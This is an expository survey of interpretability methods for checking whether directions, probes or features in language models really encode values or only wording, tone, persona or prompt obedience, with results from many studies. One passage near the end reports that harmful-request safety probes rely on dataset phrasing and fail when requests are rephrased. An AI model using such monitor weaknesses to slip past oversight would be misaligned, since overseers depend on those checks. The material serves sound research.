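# Telling value representations apart from wording, tone and persona inside language models

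## What it means for a model to represent a value, and what can be mistaken for it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a machine-learning model between its input and its output. Researchers who apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often look for the internal state that encodes a particular thing, such as the truth of a statement or the model's tendency to refuse a request. Some look for values, and report that a certain part of a model encodes benevolence, altruism or the pursuit of power. This is a localization claim, a claim that a specific place inside the model encodes a specific content. Anyone who wants to monitor a model's values, or to change them without retraining the model, relies on both the place and the content being right.

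It is easy to misidentify what a representation encodes, because text that expresses a value differs from other text in many ways at once. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) looked for a representation of altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They started with 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers, and collected answers to each under ten short instructions, five encouraging altruism and five encouraging the opposite. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They ran these answers through Qwen, recorded its internal activity, and subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones. The result was a list of numbers that they could add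 to Qwen's internal activity while it wrote.

Adding three times that list made the answers sound kinder. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer on average, against 0.02 times without the addition. The list could encode altruism, a family of warm words, a gentle tone, the character of a generous person, or the presence of an instruction about how to answer. Any of these would make the answers sound kinder.

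In the Dictator Game, where one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, Qwen's average gift rose from $15 to $55. A preference for warm words is unlikely to explain that rise, but a generous character or obedience would. When Sun and Zhang repeated the procedure for forgiveness, the model's answers sounded more forgiving, but its choices in several games became less so. For example, it wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence but sent the other player around $30.

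### Directions, probes, sparse features and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B it has 3,584 entries. Each layer of the model reads the stream and adds something to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

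$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which mostly carry information from one token position to another. The other term is the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms each position separately. Because each term is a sum, a researcher can ask what a single head or neuron added.

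Much of the work on values assumes that a property corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the stream for a text $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of property $i$ in that text, and projecting the stream onto $\phi_i$ estimates it. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that some properties work this way, and clear counterexamples to the claim that all do.

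The subtraction in the altruism study is the standard way to find a direction, and goes by the name of difference in means. Given a set of texts $A$ that show the property and a contrasting set $B$,

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is usually an average over the tokens of the answer. Putting the weighted sum into this formula shows where the trouble starts:

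$$v \approx \sum_i \left(\bar\alpha_i^{A} - \bar\alpha_i^{B}\right)\phi_i$$

Every property whose average strength differs between the two sets enters $v$, in proportion to the difference. If the altruistic answers are also warmer and use the word "kind" more often, then $v$ includes warmth and the use of that word. Collecting more answers of the same sort gives a more precise estimate of this mixture but doesn't separate its parts.

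Many studies make the two sets with contrasting system prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and it can assign the model a persona, or character to play. The researcher writes pairs of opposite instructions for a trait, asks the model the same questions under both, and takes the difference in means. Sun and Zhang used this method with short prefixes to each question. The instructions determine much of what goes into that difference. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives example pairs for several traits. In one pair for "impolite", the instructions call for blunt answers on one side and courteous ones on the other, so they differ in register (tone and level of formality) and little else. A pair for "optimistic" contrasts an enthusiastic, forward-looking perspective with a guarded and doubtful one, so the model's outlook and manner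 change together. For "evil", one instruction gives priority to human suffering and the other to human wellbeing. These instructions do differ in values, but they also put the vocabulary of those values into the prompt.

A probe is another way to get a direction. It is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a label $y$ from the stream:

$$\hat y = g(w^\top h + b)$$

The weights $w$ form a direction, and $g$ turns the score into a prediction. A probe that does well on new texts shows that the information is present in the stream.

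Neither method works without labels. A sparse autoencoder does. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a few active units out of a very large number, by minimizing

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}z$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second penalizes having many units on at once. Each entry of $z$ is a sparse feature. A person or another language model names each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active. If those passages all contain the same words, the reader can't tell from them whether the feature responds to the words or to what they express.

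To find out whether any of these objects does something, researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation takes something away. For a head or neuron, this means replacing its output with zero or with an average. For a direction $w$, it means removing the part of the stream that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

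Ablation and steering can give different results. If the model holds the same information in several places, ablating one of them may leave the output unchanged, even though steering there has a large effect. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against treating an unchanged output as proof that the model does not use the information.

### When an internal state represents a value

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that a state inside a model represents something only if it both carries information about that thing and plays a part in the mechanism that produces the relevant behaviour. Carrying information is not enough because almost everything inside a model correlates with something outside it, so nearly every state would represent nearly everything.

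For values, the relevant behaviour is choosing. A value representation is an internal state that encodes how good or bad the model takes an option to be, in the context it is in, and that helps determine what the model chooses. Three conditions make this testable, and they come from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*:

- The readout of the state predicts which options the model chooses.
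- When the model's valuation of an option shifts while the option stays the same, the readout shifts with it.
- Intervening on the state changes what the model chooses.

The prediction condition is the easiest to satisfy by accident. If a model generally prefers mathematics to form-filling, a state that registers only the topic will predict its choices well. Topic is a descriptive property of the task, as coldness is of ice cream, whereas a value representation has to register that the ice cream is good. The condition about shifting valuations addresses this problem, since a description of an option should stay the same if the option does. The intervention condition addresses by-products, which track the model's valuation accurately but have no downstream effect.

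To represent one particular value, a state must meet a further condition, because it could meet all three and encode only how good an option is overall. A benevolence representation must vary with how much good an option does for other people and stay the same when the option improves in some unrelated way.

"Value" has a second meaning in this literature, taken from reinforcement learning. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use it to mean the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal.

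Studies of values in the moral or personal sense often borrow their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who described ten basic values as motivational goals found across cultures: Achievement, Benevolence, Conformity, Hedonism, Power, Security, Self-Direction, Stimulation, Tradition and Universalism. Schwartz arranged them on a circle, with compatible values such as Benevolence and Universalism next to each other and conflicting ones such as Benevolence and Achievement on opposite sides. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) extracted a direction for each of the ten by difference in means. The circle is useful here because it predicts how a direction for one value should affect the others.

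### Four claims of rising strength

"The model encodes benevolence here" can mean at least four things:

- The value can be decoded: a probe or projection at this place predicts a benevolence label.
- The component changes the text: intervening on it makes answers read as more or less benevolent.
- The component changes the decision: intervening on it alters which option the model picks or how much it gives.
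- The model ordinarily uses the component to decide, when nobody is intervening.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of risk-taking in language models, warns that a variable can be perfectly readable from the activations yet have no causal connection to what the model does. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) illustrates how this can happen. Its experiments put a cue into the prompt that changed the model's decision, then searched for where the model used the cue. The best reconstruction came from layer 3, close to the input, where the stream had barely transformed the cue's words. A high decoding score there reflects how literally the early layers preserve the prompt. Similarly, a probe for a value such as "benevolence" may score best at a layer that still holds the benevolent words.

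In the forgiveness result, the change in the text did not come with a matching change in the decision. Altruism showed a milder form of this problem. In a game about making amends for a loss, raising the steering strength from zero to five tripled the altruism rating that GPT-4.1-mini gave the answers, but the amount offered rose by only half. The ratings alone would have considerably overstated the change in conduct.

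Even when steering cleanly changes a model's decisions, it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the steered representation to make them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from association, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a particular case. Steering provides evidence of the second kind. In their terms it yields a control handle, a vector that changes the behaviour but may bundle several concepts, may be one of many that would have the same effect, and may work by a route that the model never takes on its own. Ablation helps but doesn't settle the question. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a similar problem with attention heads on simple computation tasks. A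 head can matter to the behaviour, carry decodable information and have reversible effects when ablated, and this evidence can still fail to justify the role that a researcher would like to assign to it.

Researchers often slip from one of these claims to another. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. For example, "encodes" can describe anything from a successful probe to a full causal account.

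### The rival explanations

Five other things can produce a direction that looks like a value.

A lexical cue is a word or phrase that tends to accompany the value. A component that detects "kind", "share" and "others" will separate altruistic from selfish answers almost perfectly if the altruistic ones use those words, and adding its direction may only make the words more likely. Register is harder to notice because it has no fixed vocabulary. Generous answers tend to be gentle and selfish ones curt, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) may well give higher scores for gentleness.

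Persona is harder to tell apart from value, because a character's traits include its values. A persona direction represents who is speaking, so activation along it should stay about the same whatever the options are, whereas a value representation distinguishes between the options for a given speaker. Steering a model towards a saintly character may increase the amount it gives in the Dictator Game without affecting any internal state that compares one gift with another.

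When a model gives altruistic answers because the prompt tells it to, a direction extracted from those answers may partly encode obedience to the prompt. Han and colleagues found that value directions extracted from prompted answers contain a component that strengthens compliance with instructions in general, and that directions from unprompted answers lack it.

The last thing that can be mistaken for a value representation is a general good-bad signal, which rates options without distinguishing which value makes them good. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, give a reason to take something like it seriously. They studied requests that set two values against each other, such as honesty against helpfulness or privacy against autonomy. For each pair, they built a steering direction from the other pairs only, using a single shared axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, these directions moved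 the outcome the intended way on all eight pairs tested, by an average of 42.8 points on an LLM judge's scale, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones. A researcher who had looked only at honesty and helpfulness could have found much the same axis and named it "honesty". The axis mostly contrasts protective values with helpfulness and autonomy, so it is not quite a pure measure of goodness, but it is much broader than any one of the values it steers.

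If a component were a pure case of one of these, or of a value representation, it should behave as follows.

| Test | Value representation | Lexical cue | Register | Persona | Obedience to the prompt | General good-bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary value and wording separately | Follows what the answer recommends | Follows the words | Follows the tone | Follows the character speaking | Follows the match between answer and instruction | Follows any merit, moral or not |
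| Compare a probe with a text-only baseline | Probe wins, also on new topics | Baseline matches it | Baseline matches it | Baseline matches it if the text reveals the character | Baseline matches it if it includes the instruction | Probe wins |
| Try a feature or neuron on words alone | Quiet on value words in neutral use, active on paraphrases | Active on the words anywhere, quiet on paraphrases | Active on any text in that tone | Active on anything in character | Active on instructions | Active on anything favourable |
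| Remove the vocabulary and instruction-following parts of a direction | Remainder still moves choices | Effect goes with the vocabulary | Tone still changes, choices do not | Remainder still shifts the whole character | Effect goes with the instruction part | Remainder moves choices, and looks alike for every value |
| Change the persona, keep the options | Readout of each option moves with the new choices | No change | Changes only if the tone does | Moves by the same amount for all options | Rises for whatever the prompt asks | Readout of each option moves with the new choices |
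| Steer and record the choice | Choice moves, even with no prose | Words change, choice hardly moves | Tone changes, choice hardly moves | Choice moves along with unrelated traits | Choice moves towards the instruction, if there is one | Choice moves towards any option steered up |
| Transfer to other tasks and related values | Carries over; adjacent values rise, opposed ones fall | Carries over where the words recur | Carries over to any prose, with no pattern among values | Carries over with the whole character | Carries over to instructions that involve no values | Carries over to all values, opposed ones included |

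Real directions are mixtures, so a result will usually fall between two columns, and it is then useful to ask how much of the effect each part accounts for. Tests that need little more than carefully written examples can rule out lexical cues and register early. A general good-bad signal is harder to exclude because it passes almost every test that a value representation passes, including the one with a changed persona. A choice in which one value counts for an option and another counts against it can distinguish the two.

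## Building examples in which the value and the wording vary separately

Kind words and kind decisions tend to occur together, so a difference in means between benevolent and selfish texts picks up both. Positive and negative prompts often differ in other ways too, including length, syntax, answer format and task framing, according to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrast sets automatically.

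To separate value from vocabulary, a researcher has to write the texts that rarely turn up by themselves. Suppose that a storm has cut the power and the speaker owns a generator. Crossing the decision with the vocabulary gives four kinds of text:

| | Kind words | No kind words |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent decision | "I care about my neighbours, so I'm happy to share the generator tonight." | "The cable is long enough. Next door can run their heater off the generator tonight." |
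| Selfish decision | "I care about my neighbours and I love to share, but the generator is only for my house tonight." | "The generator is for my house tonight. Next door can sit in the cold." |

The usual contrast set contains only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Let $p$ be the share of benevolent texts that contain kind words, and $q$ the share of selfish texts that do. The difference in means is then roughly

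$$v \approx \Delta_{\text{value}}\,\phi_{\text{value}} + (p-q)\,\Delta_{\text{words}}\,\phi_{\text{words}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in a property's strength between its two levels. In the usual set $p$ is close to 1 and $q$ close to 0, so the vocabulary enters at nearly full strength. With equal numbers of texts in all four cells, $p$ and $q$ are both one half and the vocabulary term vanishes. The same cells can test a component that someone has already found. If it is active throughout the left column and quiet throughout the right, it responds to the words.

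Crossing doubles the number of cells with every added property, so a set that crosses value with vocabulary, register and persona needs sixteen. Some cells also read strangely. The selfish text with kind words sounds hypocritical, and because it is one of only two selfish cells, hypocrisy enters the value direction at half strength. Researchers also can balance only the properties they think of. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that implicit imbalances can remain even in a set explicitly balanced for topic, style and length.

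### Other designs and their costs

Minimal pairs, by contrast, change as little as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds its directions from pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Length, topic and syntax are the same on both sides, so they cancel when one side is subtracted from the other. The last word differs and doesn't cancel, so in a study of values, a direction built this way would still reflect the wording as well as the value.

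Careful matching does not always remove differences in wording. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), which reuses the set, describes how the pairs were matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 candidate pairs from hand-written examples, automated checks compared the two sentences for length and similarity and scanned for keywords, and an LLM judge filtered out poor neutral sentences. A classifier that saw only which words each sentence contained could still tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones with 86% accuracy.

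The neutral sentence in a pair needs as much care as the moral one. In an earlier version of this set, results for sentences about liberty and oppression were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed "neutral" sentences that had some moral content. Neutral sentences about machines create a different problem, because the probe can succeed by detecting whether a sentence is about a person.

Paraphrasing keeps the value and changes the words, so a detector that tracks only particular words should stop responding. Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and it may change more than the words. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) includes a check in which eleven models repaired sentences full of grammatical errors. For the most damaged sentences, an LLM judge accepted only 28% to 47% of the repairs as equivalent to the original, largely because the models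 had added details such as "last night". Ordinary paraphrasing is easier than repair, but someone still has to check that the paraphrases preserve the facts relevant to the value.

Negation keeps the word but changes the value. "She did not abandon the patient" contains "abandon" but describes decent behaviour. If every negated sentence describes good behaviour, "not" predicts the label, so the set also needs negated sentences that describe bad behaviour, such as "He did not share the food." Refraining from harm is also less good than helping, so negated sentences tend to fall near the middle of the value scale, where even a real value representation would give a weak signal.

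Quotation separates using a word from mentioning it. In 'The poster in the hallway had "kindness" printed on it', nobody is being kind. Language systems often fail to make this distinction. In counterspeech, people repeat hateful or false statements to rebut them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how automated filters then classify the rebuttals as harmful. A component that responds to "kindness" on a poster as strongly as to a kind act has the same weakness. People writing informally often leave out the quotation marks, so a test with tidy punctuation is easier than ordinary text.

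The researcher can also leave out value words and convey the value through consequences. "He put his suitcases on the last two seats of the lifeboat" and "He threw his suitcases off the lifeboat, which freed two seats" contain no moral vocabulary, but the acts they describe differ greatly in moral value. The model has to infer who gains and who loses, which a small model may fail to do. If it responds the same way to both sentences, the researcher can't tell whether it lacks a representation of the value or didn't follow the story. Asking the model separately who benefits can settle this.

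All of these designs label a text by what someone thinks it expresses. The alternative is to label each option by whether the model picks it, as Gilg and colleagues did by fitting utilities to choices between tasks. This avoids relying on an LLM judge. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that such a judge shares many biases with the model it scores and so tends to approve of stereotypes, for example by rating an overly aggressive reply as a good portrayal of an irritable person.

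When labels come from choices and the generous option is always "A", the direction will encode a tendency to answer "A". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses this problem in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model's failures were concentrated on one answer, so a direction that contrasted successes with failures mostly captured the preference for a label. Extracting the direction by principal component analysis instead of difference in means had the same problem. Balancing the answers within each set or swapping the labels addresses this. A choice also reflects all of the model's values at once, so choice labels identify one value only if the options set that value against another.

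### A moral probe on sentences that share their verb

Minimal pairs become more informative when both sentences contain the morally loaded verb and something milder decides whether the act is good. Reblitz-Richardson curated 200 such pairs by hand, 50 in each of four constructions:

| What varies | Example, with the moral version first | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
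| Recipient | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

Each sentence had to be 8 to 20 words long and within two words of its partner's length. Paired sentences had to share at least 60% of their content words, and neither could contain any of 47 strongly charged words such as "murder" or "stole". The set took about five rounds of rewriting, because a contrast that depends on context tends to require changing several words and the overlap rule allows only one or two changes.

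If the two halves of a pair differ in a single word, that word is always enough to tell them apart, however mild it is. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how well a classifier could do using only the words, and treated the result as a baseline. The classifier scored 0.63 on the whole set, where guessing would score 0.50. Each pair went entirely into either the training or the test data, so training on one half couldn't help the classifier when it was tested on the other.

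The probe read the internal activity of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. At its best layer it scored 0.858. Within the four constructions it scored 0.20 to 0.28 above the word-only floor, with the largest gap for the role pairs, where the words help least. In a harder test, the probe was trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. The probe still averaged 0.848, while the word-only classifier fell to 0.598.

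This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on recognizing particular words, but weaker evidence for Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model works out the morality of each act from context. The word-only classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, while the model very likely represents both as pleasant. In six of the eight sample pairs the paper prints, the moral sentence has the more pleasant word, so a probe that detected only pleasantness could also transfer between constructions and score above the floor. The recipient pairs count against this explanation, because "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" and the probe scored at least 0.80 on every construction it hadn't trained on. A paraphrase test would help settle this, but Reblitz-Richardson left it for later work.

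The labels are also debatable. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger is odd more than immoral, and a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner is arguably still taking a bribe. This is a general problem with the design, because when two sentences can differ in only one or two mild words, the moral difference between them is smaller and people may disagree about it. The study also tests only decoding, in one small model, and not whether the decoded information affects any of the model's choices.

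Published snapshots from throughout OLMo's training show that a high probe score can be misleading. Averaged over layers, accuracy on the "betrayed"/"greeted" pairs passed 0.70 after 1,000 training steps and levelled off at 0.96. On the pairs with a shared verb, it passed 0.70 after about 5,000 steps and levelled off at 0.77. Reblitz-Richardson trained similar probes for sentiment and syntax, and the four probes passed 0.70 in order of how well words alone predict the label in each set: 0.86 for the "betrayed"/"greeted" pairs, 0.80 for sentiment, 0.63 for the shared-verb pairs and 0.59 for syntax. A moral probe that succeeds early and almost perfectly may therefore be detecting mostly words that predict the label.

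### How moral value affects judgments of grammar and price

Careful wording can't help if the model itself conflates different kinds of value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya tested for this with a factorial design based on 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. In one set of 68 sentences, they wrote each action with four levels of grammatical error, from none ("I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life") to severe ("I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes"). In a second set of 68, they kept the grammar intact and added a background object at four price levels. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

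People rated morality and grammaticality almost independently in the first set, with a correlation of 0.05. In the second set, their moral ratings had the same correlation with actual retail prices (people did not rate price). When Qwen2.5 7B rated the same sentences, the correlation was 0.46 between its moral and grammar ratings and 0.73 between its moral and price ratings. It gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, while people gave it 8.22.

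Qwen's moral ratings influenced its price ratings, but not the other way round. Its moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with human moral ratings and hardly changed with grammar or price. Its price ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the prices and followed its moral ratings much more closely. A study that looked only at moral ratings would have missed this influence.

The effect varies widely between models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlation between price and moral ratings was 0.89. Gemma 3 27B mostly kept morality separate from price, but not from grammar. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no sign of either effect. The number of parameters predicted little, but models from the same family tended to behave alike. Asking the affected models to reason step by step before rating largely removed the problem. The correlation with grammar was no longer significant in any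 of the 11 models that had shown it, and the correlation with price remained significant in only 4 of 19. So these models can distinguish the kinds of value, but often don't when they answer immediately.

Cho and colleagues extracted a direction inside the models for each kind of value by difference in means, using 48 good and 48 bad actions for the moral direction. They then projected the crossed sentences onto these directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75 at layer 21. The result for price was less clear, with a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. Only the test sentences were crossed. The good and bad actions used to extract the moral direction differ in topic and vocabulary as well as morality. For example, the good actions include smuggling water into a besieged city, and the bad ones include setting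 off a nuclear device in an ocean trench. The internal results are therefore weaker evidence than the ratings, which don't depend on how a direction was extracted.

#### Sentiment, rarity and brand names

Good deeds are pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant, so the model might be responding to sentiment rather than morality. To test this, Cho and colleagues wrote two more sets of examples about morally neutral events, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat behind a cupboard, and crossed them with grammar and price as before. Sentiment affected grammar ratings less than morality did in all 11 models, with an average correlation of 0.18 for sentiment and 0.37 for morality. Sentiment had a significant effect on price ratings in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, its correlation with price ratings was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality, so pleasantness alone could account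 for the morality result in that model.

A second check partly restores the moral explanation. Morality and sentiment were perfectly correlated in Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the original sentences. Cho and colleagues wrote new sentences in which good acts come with unpleasant circumstances and bad acts with pleasant ones, which reduced the correlation to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. After they controlled for sentiment, Qwen's moral ratings still correlated with its grammar ratings (0.30) and its price ratings (0.46). Both sentiment and morality probably contribute to the price effect in Qwen. Claude, rather than people, rated the new sentences.

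Rarity could also have explained the link between morality and grammar, since immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual in text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, correlated at −0.59 with Qwen's grammar ratings but only −0.15 with its moral ratings. The link was still 0.49 after adjusting for perplexity, and 0.40 in a version of the set that matched perplexity across error levels.

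Expensive objects also tend to have famous names. Cho and colleagues rebuilt the price direction from unbranded items, for instance replacing "Banksy painting" with "famous painting", and the overlap with morality became stronger on average. This shows that the direction doesn't depend on brand names, but the price ratings still might, because the sentences that the models rated named the brands.

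#### Why removing the moral direction once was not enough

Cho and colleagues then edited the models' activations while they rated the sentences:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\hat d\,\hat d^\top x$$

Here $\hat d$ is the moral direction scaled to length one. Setting $\alpha = 1$ is ordinary ablation. This didn't reliably change even the models' moral ratings, so Cho and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$, which they call double ablation. It flips the component's sign without changing its size, so along this direction a cruel act looks like a kind one.

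With the flip, the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human ones fell from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings moved closer to human ones. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that moral information ordinarily interferes with judgments of price and grammar.

They aren't sure why single ablation failed, and suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly. Suppose that a price rating picks up an amount $m$ of moral content from this direction and an amount $r$ from other places. Ordinary ablation removes $m$ and leaves $r$. Flipping the direction's sign leaves $r - m$, which is close to zero if the two are similar in size, so the flip could cancel interference that ablation leaves behind. But the flip also gives the model false moral information, so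 it is closer to steering than to removal. The result shows that the moral direction can affect judgments of price and grammar, but not how much of the interference normally passes through it.

As controls, Cho and colleagues checked ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather, and found that their directions had no effect on them. None of those ratings is a judgment of how good something is. Controls for a supposed benevolence direction should also include judgments of merit that have nothing to do with morality, such as whether a sentence is well formed or what a watch would sell for, collected under the same steering as the moral choices. Price is especially important to check in economic games. The Dictator Game measures altruism in dollars, so a direction that also shifts the model's estimates of what things are worth could change the size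 of a gift without making the model more generous.

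## Checking a probe against baselines that see only the text

Even carefully matched sentences, such as Reblitz-Richardson's pairs with a shared verb, leave some cues in the wording. A text-only baseline shows how much such cues could contribute to a probe's score. It is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but without the model's activations, so a probe could match its score just by detecting the same cues. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats the strongest baseline, and what the activations add is

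$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{best probe accuracy} - \text{strongest baseline accuracy}$$

Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can greatly change how impressive its accuracy looks. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe trained to tell ten emotions apart reached 63.6% accuracy, while guessing would score 10% and a classifier that only counted words reached 54.6%. The activations therefore added nine points over word counts.

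A researcher would usually start with the cheapest controls:

| Control | What it rules out | What can still pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | A probe flexible enough to fit anything | Any cue that goes with the real label, including single words |
| Word counts | Individual words and short phrases | Synonyms, tone, phrasing the counts miss |
| Hand-written keyword detector | Cues a person can name, even if the training texts lacked them | Cues nobody thought of |
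| Another model's text embedding | Whatever a general-purpose encoder captures about the text | Better reading comprehension |
| Held-out topics and sources | Habits of one topic or dataset | Cues that all the sources share |
| Newly written items | The templates and phrases of the training set | Cues that the task forces into any wording |

### Random labels

A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 weights, so it can usually fit a few hundred training texts perfectly even when their labels are random. Its accuracy on those texts therefore means very little. The simplest check is to shuffle the training labels, repeat the whole procedure and score the result on the test texts. With shuffled labels, the emotion probe's accuracy fell to 10.6%, about the level of guessing. If the researcher chose the best layer by its test score, they should choose it the same way in the shuffled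 run, because picking the best of 28 layers raises the score a little even when the labels are random.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a stricter version for probes that label each word with its part of speech. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by memorizing which label belongs to which word. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

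$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels may reflect a greater ability to memorize. Selectivity also matters for claims about which layer encodes a property. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

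*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this measure because a control task hardly resembles language. For example, "love" must get the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe looked the least selective on a control task, although its other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing to success on random labels.

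Recent studies adapt the idea to whatever patterns a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead the model to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control. A study of values can use the same controls with scenarios in place of positions. Giving each scenario a random label tests whether the probe can succeed by recognizing the storm and the generator, and shuffling labels within each scenario tests whether it separates the kind decision from the selfish one.

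Testing a probe on random labels can't reveal that it relies on a lexical cue. A probe that detects the word "kind" would do well on real benevolence labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this seems too strong for values.

### Word counts, keywords and text embeddings

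The usual word-count baseline represents each text by the counts of its words, and often of its pairs of adjacent words. TF-IDF weighting reduces the influence of words that appear in many of the texts, and logistic regression predicts the label from the weighted counts.

A text-only baseline is nearly as accurate as many safety probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to detect harmful requests. The probes reached over 98% accuracy on unseen requests from the same datasets. A simple classifier based on words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

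Similar scores don't prove that the two classifiers rely on the same cues, so Wang and colleagues tested the probes further. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. Much of what the probes had learned was evidently the phrasing of the harmful datasets, which the ordinary instructions used as harmless examples didn't share. This result applies to probes trained on those datasets, and the models may still represent harm in some other way.

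A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared four text-only classifiers for harmful requests by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The classifier using length alone scored 0.508, single words 0.679, single words and word pairs 0.680, and sequences of three to five characters 0.728. Only the last, as the strongest baseline, gives a fair estimate of the probe's margin over text alone.

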